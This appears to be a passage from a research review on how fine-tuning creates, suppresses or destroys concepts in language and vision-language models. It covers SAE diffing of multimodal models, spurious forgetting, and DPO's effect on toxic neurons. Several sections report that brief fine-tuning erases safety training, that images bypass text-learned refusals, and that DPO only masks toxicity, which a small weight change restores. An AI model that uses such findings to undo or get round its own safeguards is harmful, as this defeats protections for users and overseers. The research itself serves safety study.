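The model attached a new label to each group of subjects when the original activations already grouped them in a linearly readable way. Otherwise, it mostly memorised the examples and built no new grouping, even though training ran for 20 passes through the data and could change every weight. The experiment is a limited test of emergence because the training sets could contain as few as four subjects per answer, which may be too few to build a category from. The link between readability and learning is also only a correlation, since nobody has yet tested whether making a relation more readable improves learning.

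Teaching a model an invented word is a stricter test of the same idea. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposes adding a word to a model's vocabulary and training only its *embedding*, the vector that represents the word at the input. All other weights stay frozen, so the model's output changes only when the word appears. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) applies this method to concepts such as very short answers, using training examples that average 90 words where the model would normally write 787.

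A learned word works only through layers that have not changed, so the model's ability to respond to it already existed. The word can therefore give people a way to refer to something the model could already represent, including things they had no name for, but it can't give the later layers a new way of processing a concept.

### Selection among old concepts, or a limit of the dictionaries

The simplest reading of these results is that fine-tuning mostly selects among concepts the model already has. It strengthens an existing character, moves a claim to the other side of an existing distinction, or gives an existing group a new label. Besides failures to find anything new, there is positive evidence for this reading. Directions from the original model reproduce the behaviour in that model, and its activations predict how far the effects of training will spread.

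Alternatively, researchers may keep finding old concepts because their tools favour them. For their studies of persona features, Wang and colleagues trained a dictionary on the base model, and Vetter and colleagues used published dictionaries. Both then kept the features that worked when added to a model without harmful training, which is close to testing whether a feature is old. Crosscoders can in principle find new features, but they favour shared ones and produce false "new" ones. They also leave part of the activations unexplained, and a new concept could be in that part. Most of the experiments were also short, and a few thousand examples are little to build a new concept from when strengthening an old one already lowers the loss.

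For brief, narrow fine-tuning, the evidence better supports the view that training selects existing concepts than that it creates new ones. The evidence doesn't extend to all fine-tuning, and the facts from the biomedical databases show that training can add information the original model lacked. A fairer way to search for new concepts would be to train a dictionary on the fine-tuned model as well, take the features that have no counterpart in the original, and try to read each of them from every layer of the original with a new probe. It would be better to run this search on language models trained on a kind of input they have never received than on another set of text answers. Candidates include features for spatial relations in models trained on images.

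## How a language model's concepts change when it is trained on images

Training a language model on images is a stricter test of whether fine-tuning creates concepts than training it on more text. In most models that take images, the image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and computes a vector for each one. The connector network, or *projector*, converts these vectors to the size of the language model's token vectors. The language model then receives the converted patches, followed by the words of the question:

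$$X = [P(v_1), \dots, P(v_N),\ t_1, \dots, t_M]$$

Here $v_i$ is the vector for patch $i$, $P$ is the projector, and $t_j$ is the vector for text token $j$. A 224 × 224 pixel image cut into 14 × 14 pixel patches gives 16 × 16 = 256 patches. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the text tokens can use information from the image, but the image tokens can't use the question that follows them.

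Developers usually train the projector first on captioned pictures, then train the projector and language model together on questions and answers about pictures. They can also freeze the language model, so its weights and therefore its set of concepts stay the same.

### Images in a frozen language model

In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) tested how far a frozen language model's existing concepts can represent images. They connected the image encoder CLIP to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B through a linear projector and trained only the projector. They then took SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations and applied them to the image tokens at every layer.

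They measured how well the SAEs reconstructed the image tokens, how many features were active, and whether those features were related to the image. For the last measure, they discarded features that were active on a large share of inputs and took the three most active of the rest. GPT-4o then judged whether any of the three features' descriptions strongly matched something in the image. All three measures levelled off at around layer 18 of 26. In earlier layers, the SAEs reconstructed the image tokens less well and the descriptions matched the image less often.

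The language model had not changed, so the projector must have learned to produce input vectors that the model's fixed layers would turn into existing features, such as one for dogs. The match appears in later layers, but the early layers may still contain visual information that an SAE trained on text cannot describe. Venhoff and colleagues compared the images with text versions of the same examples, but not with mismatched images, which would show how often a description matches by chance.

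The frozen model answered only 39.6% of the questions in GQA, a test about the contents of photographs, compared with 62.0% for LLaVA-1.5, whose language model is larger and was also trained on images. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that reasoning about images depended mainly on what the language model had learned from text, while perception depended more on training with images. If training on images adds new concepts, they are therefore more likely to concern perception.

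### Retraining Llama's dictionaries on LLaVA-More

In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) looked for such concepts in LLaVA-More, which combines CLIP with a version of Llama 3.1 8B further trained on images. They started from published SAEs for the original Llama, with about a million features over 32 layers, and continued training them on LLaVA-More's activations for 50,000 questions about photographs. Each feature kept the same number, as in stage-wise diffing.

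Naghashyar and colleagues trained several versions of the dictionaries on different tokens. The version trained on text tokens left 0.5% of the variance in the activations unexplained, compared with 3.7% for image tokens and 3.2% for all tokens. When image tokens were included, many feature directions turned sharply in the early layers, where the projector's output looks least like text. After such a turn, a feature with the same number may no longer represent the same concept, so the angle between its old and new directions means little. The researchers therefore compared only the text-token dictionaries. These can still reflect visual information, because text tokens collect it through attention, but they would miss a new concept that exists only at the image tokens.

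#### Two selection tests

The researchers kept a feature if it passed two tests. First, the cosine between its directions in the original and retrained dictionaries had to be in the lowest 25%. The second test, which the paper calls visual energy, required the feature's average squared activation on the image questions to be above a small threshold. About 5% of the features passed both.

The name "visual energy" is misleading because, according to the paper's appendix, the researchers computed it on text tokens only. A feature that responds to the word "left" in a question could therefore pass even if the picture has no effect on it.

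A more basic problem with the first test is that some features would rank in the lowest quarter even if image training had changed nothing, because retraining the dictionary causes small random differences. The ranking shows which features turned most, but not whether they turned far or whether images were the cause.

Later measurements on another model, PaliGemma 2, give a rough idea of how much of the rotation is random. In that model, the cut-off for the lowest quarter of features was a cosine of 0.881. When the researchers retrained the dictionary twice with different seeds, the same feature had an average cosine of 0.93 between the two runs, and about 16% of features were below 0.9. Many features near the cut-off could therefore be there by chance. The ten spatial features the researchers studied most closely were more stable, with an average cosine of 0.98 between runs, so chance is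 an unlikely explanation for their rotation.

The change in text is harder to rule out as a cause. Bricken and colleagues used two training routes to separate the effect of a new model from that of new text. Here both changed at once, from Llama with general text to LLaVA-More with short questions about photographs. Retraining the dictionary on the original Llama with the same questions and no pictures would separate the two effects, but neither this study nor its successor reports that control.

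#### Finding spatial features

To find features for spatial relations, Naghashyar and colleagues kept those that were active more often on questions containing words such as "left" or "above" than on image questions in general. To try to remove features that respond only to wording, they then replaced each question with a neutral prompt, such as "Describe the positions of objects in the image," and dropped features that were no longer active. However, the word "positions" is itself a spatial cue.

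The next step was to trace what activates these features. The researchers replaced the image vectors with an average over many pictures and estimated each attention head's contribution:

$$s = \left|(z_{\text{averaged}} - z_{\text{real}})^\top\, \nabla_z\, (d_f'^\top h)\right|$$

where $z$ is the head's output, $d'_f$ is the feature's direction in the retrained dictionary, and $h$ is the activation that the feature helps to describe. A few heads in the middle layers had most of the influence. One of them, in layer 13, attended to the relevant objects in several questions about things on top of other things, whereas low-scoring heads did not. These attention maps are selected examples, and the study did not test whether the same heads already linked objects to positions in the original Llama's text.

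#### Removing the features

Finally, the researchers removed single feature directions at the text tokens and tested LLaVA-More on yes-or-no questions about spatial relations. They tested each feature on the relation it seemed to represent. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for six of them:

| Relation | Layer | Questions about that relation | General image questions | Control |
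|---|---|---|---|---|
| above | 7 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −0.9 |
| across from | 11 | −13.3 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| below | 9 | −11.2 | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| left of | 12 | −10.2 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| at the right side of | 14 | −10.0 | −0.3 | −2.7 |
| beside | 18 | −8.0 | −0.3 | 0.0 |

The features clearly matter for these questions and hardly matter for others, but the drops are too small to support the paper's statement that removing one can "selectively disable spatial reasoning". Some of the samples are also small. For example, the "across from" result is based on 94 questions, so the drop is about a dozen answers.

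The first paper and its follow-up also describe the experiment differently, even though their figures are the same to the second decimal. In the first paper, the researchers remove the direction at one layer and use a random feature from that layer as the control. In the follow-up, they remove it at every layer, and the control is the same feature tested on non-spatial relations. At least one of the descriptions is probably wrong for these figures.

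### The same method on three models

The follow-up is Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, from August 2026. It adds two models, a safety task and several controls that the February study lacked. The average drops below are for the eight to ten spatial features with the largest effects in each model:

| Model | Language model inside | Features passing both tests | Average drop on spatial questions |
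|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-More | Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 10.1 points |
| PaliGemma 2 | Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 12.3 points |
| InternVL3.5 | Qwen3 1.7B | 13% | 14.6 points |

Removing ten random features from PaliGemma 2, one at a time, lowered spatial accuracy by only 0.5 points on average. When the researchers selected features only for being more active on spatial questions, removing them lowered accuracy by 15.1 points on those questions and 25.9 points on general ones. With the full selection procedure, which includes the rotation test, accuracy fell by 12.3 points on spatial questions and 0.1 points on general ones. This procedure seems to exclude features that the model needs for almost everything.

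The other two tasks, both in PaliGemma 2, were reading text in pictures and responding to harmful requests whose intent is clear only from the picture. The February study had already found features for reading text but had not tested the effect of removing them. Removing each of five text-reading features lowered accuracy on the matching kind of text by 10 to 28 points. For the harmful requests, the best feature in each of six categories reduced the rate of successful attacks by 18 to 28 points. The average reduction across all 1,061 candidate features was 9.7 points. Some candidates made the model's output collapse, which also stops an attack, and the researchers had to filter these out afterwards.

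#### How much the features depend on the image

Batra and colleagues kept the text fixed and changed the picture to see how much each feature's activation fell:

| Features | Another picture | Blank picture | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | −7.2% | −8.3% | −13.2% |
| Harmful requests | −4.2% | −21.8% | −8.6% |
| Reading text | −16.6% | −36.8% | −28.7% |

The researchers conclude that the features are grounded in the image, which is at least partly true of the features for reading text. But the spatial features kept more than 90% of their activation when the picture was blank, so they respond mainly to the question. They look like existing features for spatial language that the model now also uses for pictures, rather than new visual concepts.

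#### Rotated or new

A full comparison of the two PaliGemma 2 dictionaries supports this view. Batra and colleagues classed 96.4% of the features as preserved, 3.4% as rotated and 0.2% (971 features) as emergent. No feature's best match in the other dictionary had a different number. About 15,000 features were rotated or emergent, while about 85,000 passed the two selection tests, so at least four fifths of the "adapted" features counted as preserved. Nine of the ten main spatial features were in the most rotated quarter of their layer.

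The comparison may underestimate how much is new, because the dictionary starts from the old features and is trained on short questions, so training is unlikely to replace many of them. The 971 emergent features are the obvious candidates for new concepts, but the paper does not examine them separately.

Batra and colleagues nevertheless conclude that most of the spatial features come from multimodal fine-tuning and not from the original language model. Their evidence is that removing the same ten features lowered accuracy by an average of 3.2 points in a version of PaliGemma 2 from before instruction tuning, and by 12.3 points in the finished model. However, the earlier version could already take images, so this comparison provides no evidence about the text-only Gemma. The earlier version may also have done worse on the questions to begin with, leaving less accuracy to lose. The paper gives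 only the changes in accuracy, so readers can't check this.

Steering also suggests that the earlier version could use these directions, since adding a single feature's direction raised its spatial accuracy by 2.6 points on average. A method that also added differences in average activation at several layers raised accuracy by 12.6 points, compared with 9.0 for the standard method at one layer. Most of the benefit therefore came from the average differences.

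### Old visual concepts, new classes

An image encoder can also improve by changing how it uses what it already detects. Lim, Choi and colleagues studied this in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation* (December 2024), using CLIP, which classifies a picture by comparing it with a text description of each class. They examined versions of CLIP adapted with MaPLe, a method that adds trainable vectors to the inputs of both the image and text encoders without changing the original weights.

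They trained an SAE with 49,152 features near the end of CLIP's image encoder. For each class of pictures, they compared the features that were most widely active before and after adaptation. The results for four of their 11 datasets were:

| Dataset | Strong before and after | Only before | Only after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers102 (flowers) | 10.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 56.3% | 88.1% |
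| ImageNet (everyday objects) | 11.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 69.9% | 73.8% |
| DTD (textures) | 8.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 53.1% | 75.2% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 6.9 | 0.5 | 4.1 | 42.6% | 73.1% |

On the flower photographs, accuracy rose by 32 points while the active features stayed almost the same. Lim and colleagues conclude that adaptation mostly connected existing concepts to the right classes. Satellite images were the main exception, perhaps because they differ most from ordinary photographs. Even for these images, the features that became strong were already in the SAE, which the researchers had trained on the original CLIP.

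The new connections did not always help with classes left out of the training. On satellite images, accuracy for those classes fell from 62.4% to 55.8%. Because MaPLe can't change the original weights, it is more likely than full fine-tuning to reuse old concepts.

Boppana, Yun and colleagues, in *Multimodal Concept Mapping*, tested new visual concepts more directly by withholding certain shapes, colours and sizes while training an image encoder. The full model later did much worse on the withheld concepts, even though it had seen them during fine-tuning. The familiar concepts had appeared with seven kinds of question and the new ones with only one, and this difference in the captions may explain the gap. The language model was also frozen, so the experiment can't show how its concepts would change.

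### Text abilities after image training

Adding images can be costly for the language model's earlier abilities. Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Pre-Alignment for VLMs*, trained two sizes of Qwen3 on 558,000 captioned images and then on a million instructions about images. They tested the models on text alone, with competition mathematics (MATH-500), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond):

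| Model | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 84.8 | 77.3 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B after image training | 36.4 | 66.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 88.6 | 85.7 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3-32B after image training | 44.4 | 79.5 | 35.3 |

Both models got worse at mathematics more than at anything else. The larger model lost almost as much as the smaller one, although its developers trained it with LoRA instead of changing all the weights.

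The average text score of a smaller Qwen3 stayed at 40.2 while the researchers trained only the projector. Once they also trained the language model, the score fell to 30.8 after 10,000 image instructions, which was more than half of the total drop. It then fell to 24.2 after 250,000 and 22.8 after a million.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the early layers lose some of their language abilities because they have to adapt to image vectors that are unlike text. This fits the late match that Venhoff and colleagues found. When Yu and colleagues first passed the images through a small multimodal model to make the vectors more like text, the 4-billion-parameter model's average drop in text performance shrank from 22.8 to 15.3 points. Most of the drop remained, so the mismatch can explain only part of it.

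Other kinds of image training have milder effects. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) reports that *VIGIL*, which trains a model to rely on the picture when it is informative, changed scores on MMLU and the school arithmetic test GSM8K by less than 0.2 points. In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), reinforcement learning on multimodal data lowered text-only scores in mathematics but raised them in general knowledge. So mathematics seems more vulnerable than factual knowledge, though not every method damages it.

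#### Whether the text features survive

These scores measure behaviour, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the multimodal model Cambrian-1 scored 0.0% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. A model that gives usable answers is very unlikely to score that low, so Cambrian-1 probably wasn't giving them. The steep fall in Qwen3's mathematics scores could also be partly due to a change in how it answers, for instance if it learned to reply briefly instead of working through each step.

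The dictionary comparisons give some reason to think that much of the old representation survives. Llama's features needed little retraining to describe LLaVA-More's text tokens, and most of PaliGemma 2's features kept their directions. But those measurements used short questions about photographs. To learn whether the concepts behind the lost mathematical ability remain, researchers would have to train new probes on the multimodal model's activations for mathematics problems and measure how much text-only training restores the scores.

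Even less is known about how image training affects safety. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten adversarial examples undid a model's safety training, and fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened it. Pictures can also bypass safeguards that a model learned mainly from text. The model may still have its refusal features but fail to activate them for a harmful picture. None of these studies compares refusal features before and after image training, so they don't show whether the features are lost or just not activated.

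## Diminishment: concepts the model keeps but stops using

An ability can disappear from a model's output while the concepts behind it remain in the activations. To see how, suppose the score that a model gives to some output is

$$s = w\,x + b$$

where $x$ is how strongly a concept is active, $w$ is the readout weight in later layers, and $b$ stands for everything else that affects the output. Suppose also that the model produces the output only if $s$ is above 1. Fine-tuning can then suppress the output in three ways:

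| After fine-tuning | $x$ | $w$ | $b$ | $s$ | New probe on the old prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | reads it |
| Weaker readout | 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | reads it |
| Overriding signal | 2 | 1 | −3 | −1 | reads it |
| Missing trigger | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | fails |

When a concept's trigger is missing, the old prompts no longer activate the concept, but other prompts may still do so. Even a newly trained probe fails on the old prompts, so researchers have to probe on varied text to distinguish a missing trigger from representational forgetting.

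### Retraining only the probe

Researchers in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another, usually measured forgetting by the drop in accuracy on the old task. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) showed in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that this measure can be misleading. For example, if training only shuffled the order of the features entering a network's final classifier, accuracy on the old task would collapse even though the network had lost no information.

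They proposed freezing the network and training a new linear classifier on the old task's data. If $f_a$ is the network before it learns the new task and $f_b$ the network afterwards, *representation forgetting* is

$$T(W_a f_a(X), Y) - T(W_b f_b(X), Y)$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are the inputs and labels of the old task, $W_a$ and $W_b$ are the best linear classifiers for the two networks, and $T$ is accuracy.

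In one experiment, Davari and colleagues split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks. After an image classifier learned the second task, its accuracy on the first fell from 85% to about 63%. The accuracy of a newly trained probe on the last block of layers fell only from 85.8% to 80.1%. Probe accuracy rose slightly on the first two blocks.

The loss was larger over a sequence of ten tasks. Accuracy on the first task fell from 82% to 21%, while a new probe trained at the end reached 65%. In a network four times as wide, accuracy also ended at 21%, but the probe reached 70.5%. The wider network had kept more of the information, but measuring accuracy alone would have missed this.

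The results need a baseline, though. In the two-task experiment, a probe on the first block already reached 64%, probably from general features such as edges and colours, so a high probe score doesn't show how much the network has kept from the old task. Suppose a probe on a network trained only on the second task reached 75%. Training on the first task would then have added about 11 points, and the drop of 5.7 points would be about half of that gain.

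*Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have not agreed on one measure of representation forgetting. Retraining a probe is still the simplest way to tell whether the model has lost a concept or the classifier is outdated.

### Which task the model infers

A language model has to infer its task from the prompt, because it has no separate classifier for each one. Kotha and colleagues (2024) argued that fine-tuning disturbs this inference, so that the model treats requests for old tasks as if they belonged to the new one. If so, rewording the prompt may recover the old ability without retraining.

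Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, looked for the cause inside the model. They used *function vectors*, which summarise how a model carries out a task. To compute one, they gave the model prompts with worked examples of the task and recorded the average output $\bar h_k$ of each attention head $k$ at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, inserted these averages one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector is the sum over the ten heads with the largest effect, $S$:

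$$\theta = \sum_{k \in S} \bar h_k$$

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned four chat models on sequences of language tasks and tested them on other tasks, including answering common-sense questions and counting objects. They conclude that the models forget mainly because prompts activate the wrong function, not because training overwrites the old ones.

Some of the scores support this. As Llama-2 7B was trained on one sequence of tasks, its object-counting score fell to 67% of its original level, then rose to 122% two tasks later. If the earlier training had erased the ability, the model would have had to relearn it from the later tasks.

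Better prompts don't always help. After a sequence of classification tasks, Llama-2 7B's average score on the general tests fell from 42.2 to 37.7. When each prompt included five worked examples, it fell from 46.6 to 27.0. If the model had only misread the task, the examples should have helped. Fine-tuning may also have weakened the model's ability to infer a task from examples, which would fit Jiang and colleagues' explanation. But in that case, a model could keep an ability that clearer prompts fail to bring out.

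### Spurious forgetting

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's knowledge from its *task alignment*, the ability to apply that knowledge to a particular task. They call a drop in performance spurious if the model has lost the alignment but kept the knowledge.

Their first evidence came from safety training. A very small amount of further fine-tuning lowered the safety score of the chat version of Llama-2 7B from 100% to 0%. Training it on ten refusals that the model had written before that fine-tuning brought the score back to about 99%. None of the ten came from the original safety data. However, the score counts only responses to harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would also score well.

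#### Synthetic biographies

For a more controlled test, Zheng and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, including a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a language model from scratch in three stages:

1. The model read biographies of 100,000 people.
2. It learned to answer questions about those same people, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?" (the old task).
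3. It learned to answer the same kinds of question about 20,000 people it had never read about (the new task).

The second stage taught the model to retrieve facts it already had, while the third also required it to learn new ones. Within the first 150 of the third stage's 62,500 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

To find out whether the model still contained the facts, the researchers took copies of it from different points in training. They retrained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for the copy from the end of the third stage.

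This recovery used data from the old task, unlike the recovery with ten refusals, but the retraining questions did not contain the tested answers. A model that had lost those answers would have scored close to zero, so they must have survived in the weights. This makes the test stricter than ordinary retraining, which may teach the missing material again. However, the learning rate was 200 times lower in the second and third stages than in the first, which helped the answers survive because each step changed the weights very little.

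#### Freezing the lower layers

Zheng and colleagues also compared the weight changes from each stage. The first 150 steps of training on the new task changed the weights in much the same space as learning the old task had, which suggests that these steps mainly undid the earlier learning. Later steps changed the weights in different directions, especially in the lower layers. The activation shifts also began in the lower layers and spread upwards.

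The researchers therefore froze the lower layers, including the input embeddings, while the model learned the new task:

| Training on the new task | Accuracy, old task | Accuracy, new task |
|---|---|---|
| All weights trainable | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Partly reversing the early weight changes | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Lowest 8 layers frozen | 39.7% | 99.9% |
| Lowest 7 layers frozen, training stopped early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
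| All weights trainable, 20% of the old data mixed in | 76.9% | 99.9% |

Freezing the lower layers helped more than it should have if the only fault were a weaker readout near the output. This suggests that part of the fault lay earlier, where the model turns a question into a request for a stored fact. But more than half of the old answers were still missing from the output, so changes in the trainable upper layers must matter too.

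Some forgetting is even shallower and affects the format of a model's answers. *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) describes models that were trained on school arithmetic while being made to unlearn a second dataset. On other tests, they often stopped giving answers in the required multiple-choice format. The scoring counted every such answer as wrong, regardless of whether the model still had the relevant knowledge.

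### How preference training reduces toxicity

In the biography experiment, the loss of the old ability was an unwanted side effect. But preference training often aims to suppress a behaviour, so it matters whether the underlying ability survives. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* by using DPO to train GPT-2 medium, a small language model with 24 layers, to produce less toxic text.

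They focused on the *MLP blocks*, which follow the attention heads in each layer. An MLP block consists of neurons, and each neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ that determines when it is active and a value vector $v_i$ that it adds to the residual stream:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i^\top h)$$

The function $g$ passes positive inputs nearly unchanged and turns most negative ones into small negative numbers.

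Lee and colleagues trained a probe that told toxic comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors made insults and obscenities more likely. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

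DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations lowered the score to 0.208 but hardly changed the weights. Every group, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The toxic neurons had become less active because the activations reaching them had shifted.

In a two-dimensional example, a toxic neuron has the key $(1, 0)$ and receives the activation $(0.5, 2)$. Their dot product is 0.5, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers shift the activation by $(-0.6, 0)$, the dot product becomes −0.1 and the neuron is almost inactive, although neither its key nor its value has changed.

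Lee and colleagues traced this shift to tiny changes in many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those vectors had moved in the opposite direction to the shift, but they still contributed to it because inactive neurons have slightly negative activations, which reverse the direction of the vectors they add. For example, if 1,000 inactive neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and their value vectors each move by +0.006 along the first axis, together they shift the activation along that axis by −0.6.

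The toxic neurons were therefore intact but bypassed. To check this, Lee and colleagues made a small change to the trained model's weights, without further training, and its toxicity returned to about the original level.

#### How much do the toxic neurons explain?

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including the earlier study's first author, Lee, tested how much of the effect comes from quieting these neurons. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO and let the other neurons respond as usual.

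Patching these neurons produced between 2.5% and 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity. The highest share was in GPT-2, the only model in the earlier study.

| Model | Original toxicity | 256 toxic neurons patched | All toxicity-reducing neurons patched | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
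| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small changes across all the MLP neurons. After DPO, 52% to 58% of the neurons added less along the toxic direction than before, while the others added more. They sorted the neurons that added less into four groups, by whether a neuron's value vector pointed with or against the toxic direction and whether its activation was positive or negative. Among these neurons, those that pointed with the toxic direction became less active, and those that pointed against it became more active.

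Patching all four groups lowered toxicity about as much as DPO did, and more than DPO in two models. It worked this well partly because the researchers selected every neuron that had moved in the helpful direction and left out every neuron that had moved the other way.

Yang and colleagues avoided this selection in another experiment, which used only the original model and the toxicity probe. They changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1% each. Toxicity fell at least as far as with DPO in all four models, although text quality dropped slightly on one measure. Small changes spread over many neurons are therefore enough to suppress toxicity, but this doesn't prove that DPO works the same way.

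#### What would decide between the explanations

Both studies find that DPO barely changes the weights and leaves the model able to produce toxic text. Small changes in many places suppress the behaviour, which resembles an overriding signal more than a weakened readout. The studies differ on whether those changes work mainly by silencing a few toxic neurons or by combining to steer the model away from toxicity.

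Yang and colleagues patched activations from the trained model into the original, which shows how much of DPO's effect a set of neurons can produce alone. Patching in the other direction would show how much the effect depends on those neurons. If restoring the toxic neurons' original activity cancelled most of the effect, reducing their activity would be necessary, even if it is not sufficient. The earlier reversal experiment is similar, but it shows only that the neurons can still cause toxicity, not that DPO worked by reducing their activity.

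Path patching, the method Prakash and colleagues used to trace circuits, could separate the two routes more directly. A researcher would let the shift in activations reach the output but not the toxic neurons, then do the reverse, and compare how toxic the resulting text is.

The answer may also depend on how researchers define a toxic neuron. Both studies identified toxic neurons using a single direction, taken from a probe on the last layer. When Yang and colleagues tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another. If toxicity takes several forms, a list based on one direction will miss some of the neurons that produce it, and so underestimate how much of the effect toxic neurons account for.

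### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

Probes can detect information that a model never uses, which is a long-standing objection to them. If the original model didn't use the information either, finding it after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the ability survived. *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026) cites a similar warning from van de Ven and colleagues, so it combines probes with other kinds of evidence.

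The usual answer is ablation, as in the work of Elazar and colleagues on BERT. For a diminished concept, however, ablation in the fine-tuned model should change little, because the output has already stopped depending on the concept. Researchers can instead run the test in two steps:

1. They remove the concept's direction from the original model. If the ability fails, the original model was using it.
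2. They copy the fine-tuned model's activations at that layer into the original model. If the old ability still works, the fine-tuned activations contain the information in a form that the original's later layers can use.

Success in both steps would be much stronger evidence than a probe score. Failure in the second step would be ambiguous, as with any patch across models, but first fitting a linear map between the two models' activations would help rule out a rotation as the cause.

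Sometimes a model's own predictions show that it can still use a concept. Luo and colleagues found that behaviour changes long before the representation does. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The transformers soon stopped writing with the missing rules. But when given text that used those rules, they could still interpret it and predict the next token almost as well as possible. They needed no probe or retraining to do this, so the information was available to their own computation.

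The biography experiment provides stronger evidence than a probe alone, because the model gave the recovered facts in its own answers. But retraining had already changed the model, so the result shows that it could easily use the facts again, not that it was still using them before retraining.

### Suppression and removal

A suppressed output is therefore not evidence that safety training or *unlearning* (training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour) has removed anything. Suppression may be enough to improve behaviour in ordinary use, but it is not enough if a developer has promised to delete someone's data or if others will be able to fine-tune the model further.

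Yang and colleagues suggest that the weakness comes from how preference training works. Its loss keeps the model close to a frozen copy of itself, which preserves the quality of its text but also encourages changes too small to remove the harmful capabilities, which they describe as "merely thinly masked".

Some newer methods change the representation directly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares one such method with DPO and with NPO, a related method for unlearning. DPO and NPO made small changes across many tokens and layers, while the erasure method made larger changes, mostly in the deeper layers and at the toxic tokens. The erasure method's changes look more like removal, but their size doesn't show whether a new probe could still detect the concept.

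Erasing a concept at one layer may also leave it elsewhere. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses a loss that pushes the updated model's activations $h'_t$, over the tokens $t$ of the texts to be forgotten, towards one target:

$$\sum_t \|h'_t - c\,u\|^2$$

where $u$ is a vector and $c$ sets its length. If this worked perfectly, every token of those texts would have the same activation at that layer, and no probe there could tell them apart. Earlier layers might still hold the information. When the researchers tried an approach of this kind on toxicity, the results were poor. They attribute this to toxicity being spread over many layers, and designed an objective that covers several of them.

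To support a claim that knowledge has been removed, developers would need to train new probes at every layer, test varied prompts, and check whether the model relearns the knowledge any faster than a similar model that never saw the data. Testing the model on facts that the retraining did not include, as Zheng and colleagues did, is a useful safeguard. Even if developers don't find the knowledge, that result applies only to the prompts, layers and amounts of retraining they tried.

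## Forgetting: when the representation itself is lost

Further training can also destroy a representation, leaving nothing to recover. This is hard to establish in an ordinary language model because nobody has a full list of the concepts it had before fine-tuning, and a probe may fail just because researchers looked for the wrong thing. In experiments on small transformers, Luo and colleagues avoided this problem by using a grammar whose hidden structure they knew completely. The models stopped writing with some grammar rules long before they lost the ability to interpret those rules.

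### A grammar with known hidden structure

The grammar, called the Random Hierarchy Model, builds each sequence as a tree. It starts with one of 24 symbols, replaces it with a pair of symbols, then replaces each of those with another pair, and so on for four levels in total. The transformer receives only the resulting sequence of 16 tokens.

In the main experiment, each symbol at every level can become any of six pairs, and the grammar picks one at random. The six pairs are synonyms because they stand for the same symbol. If A can become BC or DE, for example, a model has to recognise A in both to predict what can follow. No pair belongs to two symbols, so each sequence has only one possible tree.

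This grammar can produce about 11 trillion sequences. The transformer had four layers and 12.6 million parameters. Its first training used 128 million of these sequences, so it could not have learned the language by memorising examples.

Luo and colleagues then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on sequences made with the other three. The new data contained no new rules and did not penalise the deleted ones, which never appeared.

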